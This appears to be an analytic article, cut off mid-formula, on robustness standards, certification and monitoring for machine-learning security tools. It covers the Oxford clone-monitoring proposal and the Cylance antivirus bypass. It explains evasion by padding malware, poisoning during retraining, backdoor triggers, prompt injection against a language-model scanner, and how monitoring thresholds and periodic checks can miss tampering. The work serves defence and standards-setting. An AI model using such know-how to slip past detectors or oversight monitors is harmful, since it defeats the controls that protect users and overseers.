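# Standards and certification for AI robustness from design through deployment

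## What robustness, standards and certification mean for AI

Robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep a stated level of performance under stated disturbances, whether accidental or hostile. A standard is a published document that sets requirements or methods, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. All three matter in computer security, where companies and governments use machine learning to find malicious programs, break-ins and unusual behaviour on networks. Attackers therefore have a reason to target the machine learning systems themselves. A 2019 proposal from Oxford would replace trust in these systems with control over them. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes robustness a legal requirement for the systems it classes as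 high-risk.

### A malware detector from design to retirement

Older antivirus products detect malicious files mostly by comparing them with a list of known threats. A machine-learning detector is instead trained on examples. Its developers collect many files already labelled harmful or harmless and turn each into a list of measurable features, such as the system functions a program calls or the text it contains. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match most of the labels. The finished model scores each new file, and the product blocks files that score above a threshold the developers chose.

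The detector's lifecycle is the series of stages it passes through. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, a vocabulary standard from the two main international standards bodies, lists these as inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, and retirement. At inception the company decides which files the detector will judge and which errors would do the most harm. During development, the developers collect and label files and train the detector. For verification they need files that were not used in training. In the usual practice, which Freiesleben and Grote describe in *Beyond generalization* (2023), one set of data trains the model, a second helps the developers choose its settings, and a third, held back until the end, is used to estimate its error.

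Then the company installs the detector on customers' machines, where it encounters unlabelled files. The company watches for mistakes, retrains the model on newer files and ships the new version. Some products, called self-learning systems, also keep learning from new data while in use. At retirement, the company withdraws the model and disposes of it and its data. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, divides the same lifecycle into five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Under either scheme, much of the lifecycle comes after the sale.

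### Robustness of what, and to what

If the company now advertises the detector as robust, a customer still learns nothing from the claim. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to definitions that are too abstract to test. A technical report on neural networks, which the European standards bodies have adopted, describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no detector does. A more modest definition, that small changes in the input should cause only small changes in the output, doesn't specify which changes count, how small they must be or which output matters. Tamponi and colleagues replace it with two questions: robustness of what, and robustness to what?

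The first question is which measure of performance has to hold steady. Accuracy is a poor choice for malware detection. If one file in a thousand is malicious, a detector that blocks nothing is right 99.9% of the time. More useful measures are recall, the share of malicious files that the detector catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. Improving one often worsens the other, and which matters more depends on the use. As Tamponi and colleagues point out, a shop may accept false alarms if its cameras catch most shoplifters, while a video filter for children should hide some harmless films rather than show a harmful one. A hospital where a false alarm could shut down the scanner software will weigh precision and recall differently than a bank does.

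The second question is which disturbances the measure has to survive. For the detector, these might be damaged downloads, next year's legitimate software, or malware that its author has padded with harmless code. Success against one is little evidence of success against the others. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of medical image classifiers that use the same general type of neural network. In the first, researchers subjected a model that detects kidney cancer to six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. In the second, researchers trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American images as well. Both teams measured how well the model separated sick from healthy before and after the disturbance. Both could call the result a robustness test, but neither result shows how the model would handle the other kind of disturbance.

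Even with both answers in hand, somebody has to say how much loss is acceptable. Freiesleben and Grote build this into a formal definition with four parts: a target T that should stay stable, a modifier M that may change, a domain D of changes to consider, and a tolerance α. The target is robust if

d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for every m in D,

where d measures the distance between the target's value before and after the change, and "do(M) = m" means that someone actually sets the modifier to m. For the detector, let T be recall, which stands at 97% on untouched files. Let M be the way an attacker alters malicious files, and D every method of adding up to 100 kilobytes of data without changing what the program does. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the company's claim is true only if recall stays at 95% or above for all of those methods. The words "for every" do most of the work here.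 An average over random padding would not support the claim, because an attacker will look for the padding that does the most damage.

However, the formula ignores the starting level of performance, so a detector that catches 10% of malware both before and after an attack passes perfectly. Stability is useful only if the initial performance is adequate, which is why the definition at the head of this section specifies a *stated level* of performance. Tamponi and colleagues likewise assume a trained and tested system with a known baseline. The amount of tolerance to allow is then a judgement about harm. Freiesleben and Grote would allow far less for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

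### How the detector can fail, stage by stage

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. It enters at deployment, when the model is already trained. A malware author takes a working program and changes it until its score drops below the threshold. The draft European standard CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) defines such an input by its "small perturbation", a notion that suits pictures, where the change has to escape the human eye. Nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious file in that way. What limits the attacker is that the file must still run and still do its harm, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that attack methods borrowed from images tend to break that rule and produce files that could not work. Within the rule, the alteration can be large. (The draft also has a wider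 term, model evasion, that covers such cases.)

How hard it is to attack an AI model depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's training data and inner workings. In a black-box attack, they can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Black-box attacks can still be practical. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries, and an attacker can also train a substitute model, find inputs that fool it and try them on the real target.

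Data poisoning is tampering with a model's training data to change its behaviour. Attackers often don't need to break into the company to do this. Developers of malware detectors, for example, gather files from platforms that accept uploads from anyone, including attackers. NIST describes how an attacker can supply a file while an outside process, such as antivirus signatures, supplies its label. Poisoning that degrades the whole model usually shows up in the ordinary performance figures, but those figures may barely change if the poisoning only helps a few chosen files evade detection.

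A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For the detector, the trigger could be an odd string of text that makes any file containing it pass as harmless. In NIST's classification, backdoor poisoning is the only attack that requires control of both training data, to teach the model the trigger, and deployment data, to use it. A company that tests the detector on ordinary files will not find the backdoor, since none of them contains the string.

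Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives during operation. It can lower the system's performance, and it can happen without an attacker. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a model that recognises COVID-19 from symptoms recorded in 2020. By the end of 2022 the virus had mutated several times, and a dry cough and loss of smell were no longer such clear signs. Malware detectors also become outdated as programmers adopt new tools and criminals write new programs, although some of that change is deliberate.

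Maintenance is the usual remedy when a model's performance decays, and ISO/IEC's *AI system life cycle processes* (2023) provides for planned retraining. Retraining, however, gives attackers another chance to poison the training data. NIST describes attack detectors in industrial plants, which operators often retrain on data from the running plant because its normal signals change over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can cause the detector to miss a real attack later. Leaving the detector unchanged exposes it to drift, but a company that updates it must protect the training data for as long as the product is in use.

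### Who issues what

People use the words for approval loosely, and vendors have little reason to correct them. They name different things from different issuers.

| Term | What it is | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A published document of requirements or methods | ISO and IEC worldwide; CEN, CENELEC and ETSI in Europe |
| Harmonised standard | A European standard that the European Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI writes it; the Commission cites it |
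| Conformity assessment | The procedure that shows whether a product or process meets its requirements | The maker or an outside body, depending on the rules |
| Certification | A written statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard | An independent certification body |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition that a certification body or laboratory is competent | A national accreditation body |

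Harmonised standards carry the most legal weight. When a company follows one, authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"), though the company may prove compliance another way. In May 2023, CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request for standards to support the AI Act and gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Not every European standard is harmonised, and a draft is not yet a standard. CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, which went out for comment in May 2026, states on its cover that the text may change and should not be referred to as a European Standard.

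*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) describes the Act's two routes for conformity assessment: internal control, in which the provider checks its own system, and assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the task. A company can therefore declare in good faith that its product conforms without any outside examination, but that declaration is not a certificate. Accreditation bodies examine the certifier rather than the product.

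Certificates also differ in what the certifier examined. A product certificate rests on an examination of a particular version, such as version 4.2 of the detector. A process certificate covers how an organisation works. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard for process certification, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, and a company could satisfy it while selling a detector that misses padded malware. But a product certificate for version 4.2 may be little guide to version 4.3, whereas a sound process for retraining and checking carries over from one version to the next. This is an advantage for a product that changes every few weeks, provided the process includes attacks on each new version and a rule for holding back a version that fails.

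Controls, such as documentation and quality management, are easy to confuse with tests, which measure how a system behaves. Buscemi and colleagues separate the two. Under robustness to attacks they list one method, red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and they class it as a test. But they describe the assessor's task as examining *whether* adversarial testing takes place, so an assessor could complete it without learning how many attacks succeeded.

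### What a test before release can establish

Testing a learned detector supports a weaker conclusion than the same kind of test on a bridge or a lock. Engineers load-test bridges and certifiers attack locks, and buyers reasonably rely on the results.

Testers cannot try every possible input to an AI model. A file of only 1,000 bytes can take about 10^2408 different forms. Engineers can infer from a bridge span that carries 40 tonnes that it will also carry 30, but they cannot generalize from tests of a learned model in the same way, because it may classify one file correctly and misclassify another that differs by a few bytes. Mathematical certificates can guarantee robustness for some models against some narrowly defined changes to the input, but NIST observes that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no general security proofs like those that often back modern cryptography.

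If the detector catches every one of 3,000 malicious files drawn at random from some source, its miss rate on that source is below roughly 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This inference holds only for further files drawn in the same way. That condition gradually fails as the data drift, and it fails immediately when an attacker chooses the file. This is why Freiesleben and Grote insist that performance guarantees from training do not transfer to new settings.

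AI systems face attackers who search for weak points, unlike a bridge, which has to withstand loads such as wind and traffic. Burglars also study locks, but they have to open each door separately, while a file that gets past one copy of a detector will probably get past every copy of that version. Tests therefore need adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. NIST describes a history of researchers publishing defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones; in one study, adaptive attacks got around 13 of these defences. NIST still recommends testing before release because it can block many lines of attack and make attacks take more effort than some attackers are willing to put in. CEN-CENELEC's draft also offers no guarantee against all possible attacks.

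Finally, an AI system may change after it is tested. A bridge corrodes at a rate inspectors can plan for, but a model may be retrained every month. Retraining can change how a detector classifies files unrelated to the reason for the update. A self-learning system changes without a new release, so there is no obvious time to repeat the test. Unless someone has compared the two models, a test result from March is weak evidence about the model running in April.

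## The 2019 Oxford proposal to replace trust with control

By 2019, governments and standards bodies in the US, China and Europe had started work on AI standards, largely in the hope of getting people to trust AI. In *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* (2019), Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi argued that this is the wrong goal in cybersecurity. Taddeo and Floridi were philosophers at the Oxford Internet Institute, and McCutcheon worked at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a research agency of the British defence ministry. The three proposed that standards should assume a security AI may fail or fall under an attacker's control, and should require someone to keep monitoring it and be able to switch it off.

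### The argument

Their case runs in four steps:

1. To trust a system is to delegate a task to it with no control, or almost none, over how it does the task.
2. Trust is justified only if someone can assess how likely the system is to behave as expected, and what they stand to lose if it doesn't. The evidence for this is its past behaviour.
3. With AI in cybersecurity, past behaviour is poor evidence. It doesn't predict how the system will respond to a new attack, and it can't show that nobody has already planted a dormant one.
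4. Trust in these systems is therefore unwarranted. Standards should aim at reliance, which keeps some control over the task, including the power to end it.

Taddeo and colleagues don't conclude that companies should stop using AI for security. Companies can go on delegating tasks to it, under supervision.

The definition of trust comes from Taddeo, in *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010), which concerns software agents that pass tasks to one another. An agent there divides another agent's successes at some kind of task by its attempts, and compares the result with a threshold. An agent that clears the threshold gets the job unsupervised, which saves the first agent the effort of doing or checking the work. Taddeo also gives a formula. If x is the share of its resources that an agent spends on supervising or replacing the other, the level of trust is

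y = (1 − 2x)³.

No supervision gives a trust level of 1, and full supervision gives −1, which is outright distrust. An agent that uses a tenth of its resources for checking still has a trust level of about 0.51. On this scale, a company can check its detector and still partly trust it. The 2019 article is inconsistent about this, since trust means "no (or a very minimal level of)" control in one place and excludes any form of control in another. The stricter wording makes the article's conclusion too easy to reach, because almost any quality check would count as giving up trust.

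Other philosophers define trust differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most think that trust is reliance plus something more, but they disagree about what the extra thing is. One candidate is the possibility of betrayal, since a friend can betray you but a broken alarm clock can only disappoint you. On that account, nobody can trust a malware detector, supervised or not, so the question of whether such trust is warranted doesn't arise. Philosophers widely accept that close monitoring erodes trust, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* allows for some precautions, such as when parents buy extra insurance before lending a teenager the car but still trust the teenager.

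Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, make a more awkward point for the proposal, arguing that control conflicts only with a narrow kind of trust, in the other agent's willingness and competence. Control adds to the wider trust that people need before they rely on anyone, and it requires new trust in whoever does the controlling. A bank that monitors its detector has to trust the staff who set the alarm threshold and answer the alarms. Taddeo and colleagues themselves ask for "reliable suppliers". Their proposal therefore moves trust from the model to the people around it, which is probably an improvement, because an auditor can question people. Someone who rejects the definition of trust can still accept the practical advice.

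### Does past behaviour predict anything?

The proposal depends much more on the claim that a system's good record is poor evidence of how it will behave. Taddeo and colleagues support this claim with experiments in which attackers changed a system's behaviour or fooled it. In one, adding 8% of erroneous data to a drug-dosage system changed the doses of half the patients by about 75%. In another, an image classifier labelled a specially 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. Backdoors support the claim best, because a detector with a backdoor can have the same record as a clean one until the trigger appears.

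Still, the claim is too strong. A good record does support predictions about further files from the same source, though not about files that an attacker chooses. The 2010 paper puts this better by always relating trustworthiness to a particular task, so an agent could be good at collecting data about purchases and bad at keeping it private. Similarly, a detector can have an excellent record on ordinary malware and no record against an attacker who has studied it.

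The claim also applies to much more than AI. Ordinary software can hide backdoors, and a year with few attacks on a firewall is little help in predicting the next year's attacks. Taddeo and colleagues could reply that the problem is worse in AI, because people can't easily inspect its reasoning and because it can change by learning. That seems right, but how much worse varies a lot between systems. A frozen model is easier to predict than one that updates itself every night, but the article treats AI systems in general as "autonomous, self-learning agents".

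### Does "trustworthy AI" mean AI without oversight?

The Oxford Internet Institute's *New approach needed for defining AI standards in cybersecurity, say Oxford academics* (2019), the press release for Taddeo and colleagues' article, describes current trust-based standards as typically providing little or no control over how AI does its tasks. The policy documents of the time don't support this description. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which the article cites as an example of a policy centred on trust, include human oversight in the first of their seven requirements. The requirements also include a fallback plan and systems that auditors can examine. ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020) lists controllability as one way to establish trust. It defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations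 "in a verifiable way" (quoted by the software-documentation project arc42 in *ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020*). The OECD principles that Taddeo and colleagues cite in favour of continuous monitoring are also principles for trustworthy AI.

The disagreement is mostly about the meaning of "trust". The policy documents call a system trustworthy if it has passed checks, some of which continue while it is in use, whereas the article uses trust to mean going without checks. The authors can reply that the wording matters in practice, since a customer who reads "trustworthy" on a product may well pay less attention to it. The guidelines also call for "proper oversight mechanisms" only in general terms, while the article names particular controls that a certifier could look for.

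### The three requirements

Taddeo and colleagues first ask suppliers of systems that protect critical national infrastructure, such as energy and water supplies, to design and develop their models in-house and to collect, check and store the data themselves. Many AI developers rent computers and ready-made services from other companies, and a break-in at a cloud provider can expose both the model and its training data. Taddeo and colleagues accept that some attacks would remain possible. A supplier of malware detectors could check samples from public upload sites, but it could hardly collect them all itself.

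The second demand is adversarial training. One AI system produces inputs meant to fool another, which then trains on them with the correct labels. How much this helps depends on how good the attacking system is. Taddeo and colleagues therefore want standards to require this training and specify how refined the attacks must be, though they don't propose a level. For a malware detector, a standard might state which changes to a file the attacking system can make, how many attempts it gets per file, and whether it can see the detector's scores. Without such details, a company could train against a weak attacking system and still comply.

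The proposal's final recommendation is constant monitoring, defined as 24 hours a day, seven days a week. The provider would keep a clone of the system running under controlled conditions. Staff would regularly run simulated attacks on the clone to establish how it behaves, and compare the deployed system with it. If the two diverged by more than a threshold set according to the risk in each case, the monitoring would raise an alarm. Larger divergences could trigger more serious alarms.

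The authors concede that the three requirements may be too expensive for ordinary commercial products. Small and medium-sized companies might adopt them only in part, depending on their business and what they are protecting, but the authors insist on all three in full for national security and defence. This division is reasonable, but the article doesn't specify which parts a small company should keep, and a product that meets only one of the three requirements would need a certificate that states this.

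### The clone with numbers

The article leaves open how to measure divergence. The simplest method is to send every event, such as a file or a login, to both systems and count how often their verdicts differ. Take a detector that handles a million events a day. Its owner groups them into 1,000 batches of 1,000 and raises an alert whenever the share of differing verdicts in a batch exceeds the threshold. If each event has a probability d of getting different verdicts, independently of the others, then

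expected alerts per day = 1,000 × P(K > 1,000t),

where t is the threshold and K, the number of differing verdicts in a batch, follows a binomial distribution with 1,000 trials and probability d.

| System | Differing verdicts per day | Alerts at 0% | Alerts at 0.5% | Alerts at 1% | Alerts at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, identical hardware | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen, small rounding differences | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
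| Learning, d = 0.1% | 1,000 | 632 | fewer than 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning, d = 0.5% | 5,000 | 993 | 384 | 13 | 0 |
| Learning, d = 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 934 | 417 | 1 or 2 |

A 0% threshold works well for a frozen detector. Processors may round numbers differently, but if that shifts scores by a millionth on a scale from 0 to 1, and the scores are spread evenly, only about one verdict a day will flip.

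In the learning rows, the deployed detector keeps learning while its clone stays unchanged. Even without an attack, nearly every batch sets off an alert at a 0% threshold and d = 0.5%. At ten minutes per alert, 993 alerts would occupy about 21 analysts for an eight-hour day. (Alerting on each differing verdict instead of each batch would produce 5,000 alerts.) A 2% threshold removes the alerts but also most of the protection. If an attacker tampers with the deployed copy so that five of their files get through each day, those files stand out with a frozen detector and a 0% threshold. With the learning detector, they are five differences among 5,000, and no threshold on the total can pick them out.

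The 0.5% is an assumption, but researchers have a measure for this kind of change. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of samples that an old model classified correctly and its replacement gets wrong. Positive flips go the other way. A malware detector has only two possible verdicts, so whenever two versions differ, exactly one of them is right. It follows that

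d = negative flip rate + positive flip rate,

while the change in accuracy is the positive rate minus the negative rate. If learning produces 0.3% positive flips and 0.2% negative ones, accuracy rises by a tenth of a percentage point and 5,000 verdicts a day differ from the clone's. Of these, 3,000 are corrections and 2,000 are new mistakes. Counting differences can't separate them. Someone has to find out what the files really were.

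The new mistakes a model makes after an update matter even without an attacker. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) uses the term "security regression" for malware that a detector caught before an update but misses afterward. A company that has the correct labels can use an old copy of the detector to find these cases.

An owner who updates the clone to avoid the flood of alerts would do better to train it only on data that staff have checked. Copying the deployed model into the clone every night resets the divergence to zero, but it also copies whatever an attacker taught the model that day. Training the clone on the same live data exposes it to the same poisoned samples. If the clone learns only from checked data, the divergence reflects the effect of the unchecked data, although much of that effect will come from harmless drift.

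Permanently freezing the detector doesn't solve the problem either, because malware evolves constantly, as *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes. *Fast & Furious* (2022) recommends that, ideally, the current classifier and its possible replacements run in parallel. This resembles a clone system, but its purpose is nearly the opposite, since the developers expect the candidates to differ from the current model and want to switch quickly to a better one when the data change.

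### What an identical copy will miss

If the deployed detector and its clone are identical and receive the same input, they give the same output, whether it is right or wrong. A padded malicious file that gets past the detector also gets past the clone, so the divergence between them is zero. Similarly, a clone of the image classifier would also label the 3D-printed turtle, one of the article's own examples, a rifle. If the model had a backdoor before it was cloned, both copies have it, and the trigger makes both give the attacker's answer.

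Comparing verdicts on the same inputs can therefore reveal a change made to one copy after the two were separated, but only once an input arrives whose verdict the change affects. This suits the attacks that most worry Taddeo and colleagues, in which someone takes control of a system and alters its behaviour. It does not help against evasion, in which the attacker changes the file rather than the model.

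The owner of a frozen model can also use a check that takes much less computation than running a clone. They can compute a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single byte, and repeat this every few minutes to compare the result with the original. This would reveal even a backdoor whose trigger has never appeared, as long as the attacker added it after the first fingerprint was taken. The clone also checks everything outside the file, such as the code that extracts features or the model's copy in memory, which attackers can tamper with too. But for a frozen model, hashing provides most of the benefit of a 0% threshold.

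### The clone as a baseline

Taddeo and colleagues may instead have meant a clone that needn't receive the live events. They insist that the clone is the same system in a controlled environment, rather than a simulation of the deployed system (a "digital twin"), and that its behaviour during simulated attacks supplies the baseline. On this reading, the owner learns how the detector behaves normally and under attack, then watches the deployed copy for departures from normal.

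This approach has some chance of detecting evasion. Say the baseline is 3,000 alarms a day. If attackers disguise 200 files that the detector would otherwise have caught, alarms drop to about 2,800. Random variation alone would typically move the count by about 55 (the square root of 3,000), so a drop of 200 is worth investigating. But the attackers may simply have sent less malware that day. And if the 200 disguised files are in addition to the usual malware, the number of alarms doesn't change. A 0% threshold makes no sense here, since the count will differ from the baseline almost every day.

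The simulated attacks are more useful than the comparison. Testers who attack the clone know which files are malicious. If 400 of their 1,000 padded files get past it, they have found a weakness in the deployed detector without risking a live network, because the two systems are the same. They can then send the same files through the deployed detector. If the model is frozen, every verdict should match, so a 0% threshold is reasonable for that test. If the model is still learning, the testers can see which known files the deployed copy has begun to miss. These tests won't find a trigger that the testers haven't thought of.

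The authors grant that a 0% threshold could make monitoring unworkable in general, but they expect small divergences to be rare, and less likely to be false alarms, in systems developed in-house and trained adversarially. This argument works for a frozen system. In-house development makes tampering harder, and adversarial training may make the model more stable under attack, but neither stops a model from changing when it learns from new data. For the self-learning systems that the article describes, the 0% threshold would raise alarms about the learning itself.

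### In-house development and other companies' models

In 2019 a security company could reasonably expect to train its own detector. Some security tools now use large language models that only a few companies can afford to build. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2023), two of whom co-wrote the 2019 proposal, warned in *The Cybersecurity Crisis of Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of applications depend on a handful of providers. Users of those applications can't see how the providers tested the models. A customer that reaches a model only over the internet also can't clone it and has to rely on the provider to keep the version fixed.

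A 0% threshold is also harder to use with language models. Their output is usually partly random, so two identical copies can answer the same question differently. The security company CSIS describes AI models as "inherently non-deterministic" and expects them to drift. If randomness changed 1% of verdicts, a frozen model would produce as many alerts as the last row of the table shows.

Developing a system in-house does not prevent every attack either. Tsamados and colleagues report that attackers compromised Google's language-model version of VirusTotal, a widely used malware-scanning service, within 24 hours of its release. They used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in the material the model reads. Google owned both the service and the model. In-house development protects the model and its training data from outsiders, but a malware scanner still has to read files that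 attackers wrote.

The best reply on behalf of the proposal is that a company can control a model it did not create. Many detectors don't need a language model, and a company can still train those itself. Where it does want one, it can download a model whose weights are public, run a fixed version on its own machines, isolate it from other systems and test it with attacks before use. It then controls everything from the download onwards, but the model's earlier history remains a risk. Tsamados and colleagues describe a model on the sharing site Hugging Face with a backdoor triggered by the words "mango pudding". About 85% of the 148,000 public models there used software whose default file format can conceal malicious code.

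They therefore recommend that large providers give qualified auditors regular access to models and data, that sharing platforms check where models come from, and that developers run unverified models only in isolation. These measures are closer to the supply-chain rules in later AI security standards than to a demand to build everything in-house. For national security, where the 2019 article called for its requirements to be met in full, a government could still pay for a model of its own, but it would have to decide whether the extra control is worth using a weaker model.

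### Who took up the proposal

The main endorsement came from a task force at CEPS, a think tank in Brussels. The task force included seventeen private organisations and eight EU institutions, and *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (Pupillo, Fantin and colleagues, 2021) reported its conclusions. It recommended that standards and certification focus on reliability rather than trustworthiness, and it listed all three Oxford requirements. A shorter summary (CEPS, 2021) also named in-house development and clone systems. The endorsement was hardly independent, since Taddeo sat on the task force's advisory board and contributed the section on trust and reliability. The report repeats the argument for the clone but does not test it or propose a threshold.

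The task force also encouraged companies to share security data for training models, including across borders. A company that uses shared data can still develop its model in-house, but it can't follow the Oxford proposal's recommendation to collect all of its training data itself. On certification, Pupillo and colleagues asked for assessments before deployment and throughout a product's life, coordinated by the EU's cybersecurity agency. This answered the 2019 article's complaint that the goals of the EU's new Cybersecurity Act didn't mention AI.

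The Oxford proposal had demanded constant monitoring and expressly ruled out checks at intervals, but the task force recommended "parallel and dynamic monitoring or punctual checks", meaning checks at particular moments. Such checks take fewer resources, and they may be enough for finding weaknesses through simulated attacks, since a detector that isn't being updated keeps the same blind spots between checks. They are much worse for catching tampering. With a weekly check, the detector in the example could process seven million events under an attacker's control before anyone noticed.

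## Security detectors that were evaded, went out of date or learned from an attacker

Under the Oxford proposal, suppliers should monitor a detector constantly, but the proposal doesn't specify most of what they should measure. Some documented failures help show what to include. Two researchers got known malware past Cylance, a commercial antivirus product. Classifiers of Android apps lost much of their accuracy within two years, and a network monitor that retrained every week learned to overlook an attack. In each case, a certificate issued at release could have been accurate without revealing the problem.

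### Cylance and the padded malware

CylancePROTECT was an antivirus product that relied mainly on a neural network. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), Cylance trained it on about a billion files and retrained it roughly every six months. It scored each file from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000. To reduce false alarms, Cylance also built in a preference for certain families of legitimate software.

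In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, showed that this preference could outweigh everything else the model had learned. They bought a copy of the product, studied how it scored files, and attached text from a favoured online game to known malware. The malicious code stayed the same and still ran. The score for WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, rose from −1,000 to 545.

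The trick worked on all ten of the leading malware programs of May 2019. For a larger sample of 384 malicious files, Vice gives a success rate of about 84%, and Skylight's post gives "close to 90%", as quoted in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. Cylance reported 50% from its internal tests. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice of the flaw, gives both Cylance's figure and one of about 85%, and notes that an attacker would need little effort either way. Someone whose first file is blocked can try another.

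Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that the analysis, the bypass and the blog post took about a week altogether. Because Cylance retrained the model only about twice a year, an attacker who found the same weakness and did not report it might have used it for months.

Skylight published without warning the company first. Three days later BlackBerry (2019), which had bought Cylance that year, replied that the bypass wasn't universal and affected only one of the product's anti-malware components, in certain circumstances. The product did have other layers of defence, but Ashkenazy and Zini had already run the disguised files on a virtual machine with the product switched on, and it didn't detect the harmful behaviour once the programs started.

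BlackBerry's fix added checks for tampering with a file's features, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the strings that Skylight had used and to make similar tricks harder to find. But it thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left attackers enough room to evade the model. It inferred this from neural networks that researchers had fooled in other fields, such as face recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes such attacks harder.

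The product had done well in independent tests, and Skylight's finding doesn't contradict them. SE Labs' *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018) exposed Cylance's May 2015 model, without internet access, to 45 threats that had appeared between 11 and 33 months after the model was built. The model stopped 43 of them and raised no false alarms on 50 popular applications and 50 websites. Cylance paid for the test and chose the models, but SE Labs collected the threats itself and gave them to Cylance only after the test. The 45 threats were five variants each of nine well-known families, so they provide less evidence than 45 unrelated threats would.

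AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas ran a similar test, *Product Comparative Test* (2016), which covered real-world protection and exploits (attacks through flaws in other software). BlackBerry's *Real World AV Testing with Integrity* (2017), the vendor's own account of an AV-TEST study, describes testing products that were a week out of date and offline on 100 new malicious files. Cylance detected over 97% of the files and the best competitor 67%. These tests are good evidence about detecting new malware as criminals release it. But the most detailed report, from SE Labs, describes no files altered to fool this particular detector, and Skylight's attack consisted entirely of such alterations.

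The certificates were not very informative either. AV-TEST labeled the product "Certified" both in December 2015, when it scored 5.5 out of 6 for protection, and in October 2020, when it scored 3.

The built-in preference probably looked like an improvement at the time. Ashkenazy believed that Cylance added it because the model kept raising false alarms about games. A tester who measured false alarms and detection of ordinary malware would have had no reason to object, and might have rated the product higher for it.

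Simulated attacks like those in the Oxford proposal can reveal such a weakness, whereas watching a detector at work won't, because a missed file raises no alarm. The labels are available at once, provided the testers confirm that the altered malware still works. If the company keeps the original files as a fixed reference set, it can compare each release with the last. But the alterations have to change, because the patched product would probably have passed a test that only repeated the game's strings, and that result would have provided no information about the next trick. The CERT Coordination Center advised developers to test against public attack toolkits and to keep signatures and other traditional methods alongside machine learning.

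### Why good test scores go out of date

A detector can also get worse without anyone studying it. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured this with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. About 10% were malicious, close to the average of several estimates for Android apps in general. The team tested three published types of classifier: DREBIN, which uses a list of features from each app's code; MaMaDroid, which looks at how an app's functions call one another; and a neural network that uses DREBIN's features. They scored them with a measure that combines precision and recall:

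F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect detector scores 1, and published results for Android had reached 0.99.

Researchers commonly test malware detectors by cross-validation. They divide the files at random into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. DREBIN scored 0.91 this way and MaMaDroid 0.83. When Pendlebury and colleagues instead trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

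The random split overstates accuracy because malware comes in families of similar programs. If a family first appears in June 2016, a random split puts most of its members in the training set, and the classifier recognises the rest easily. A real detector trained in 2014 would have had no examples of the family to learn from. Taking the harmless apps from one period and the malicious ones from another can also distort a test, because the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by the version of Android they were written for.

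The share of malware in the test set also affects F₁. Among 1,000 apps of which 100 are malicious, a detector that catches 90% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would raise 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones, for a precision of 67% and an F₁ of 0.77. If 900 of the 1,000 were malicious, the same detector would raise 810 correct alarms and 5 false ones, for an F₁ of 0.94. MaMaDroid's published F₁ of 0.99 came from a set with 86% malware.

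To follow the decline, Pendlebury and colleagues scored each of the 24 test months separately and summarised the monthly curve as the area under it:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1,

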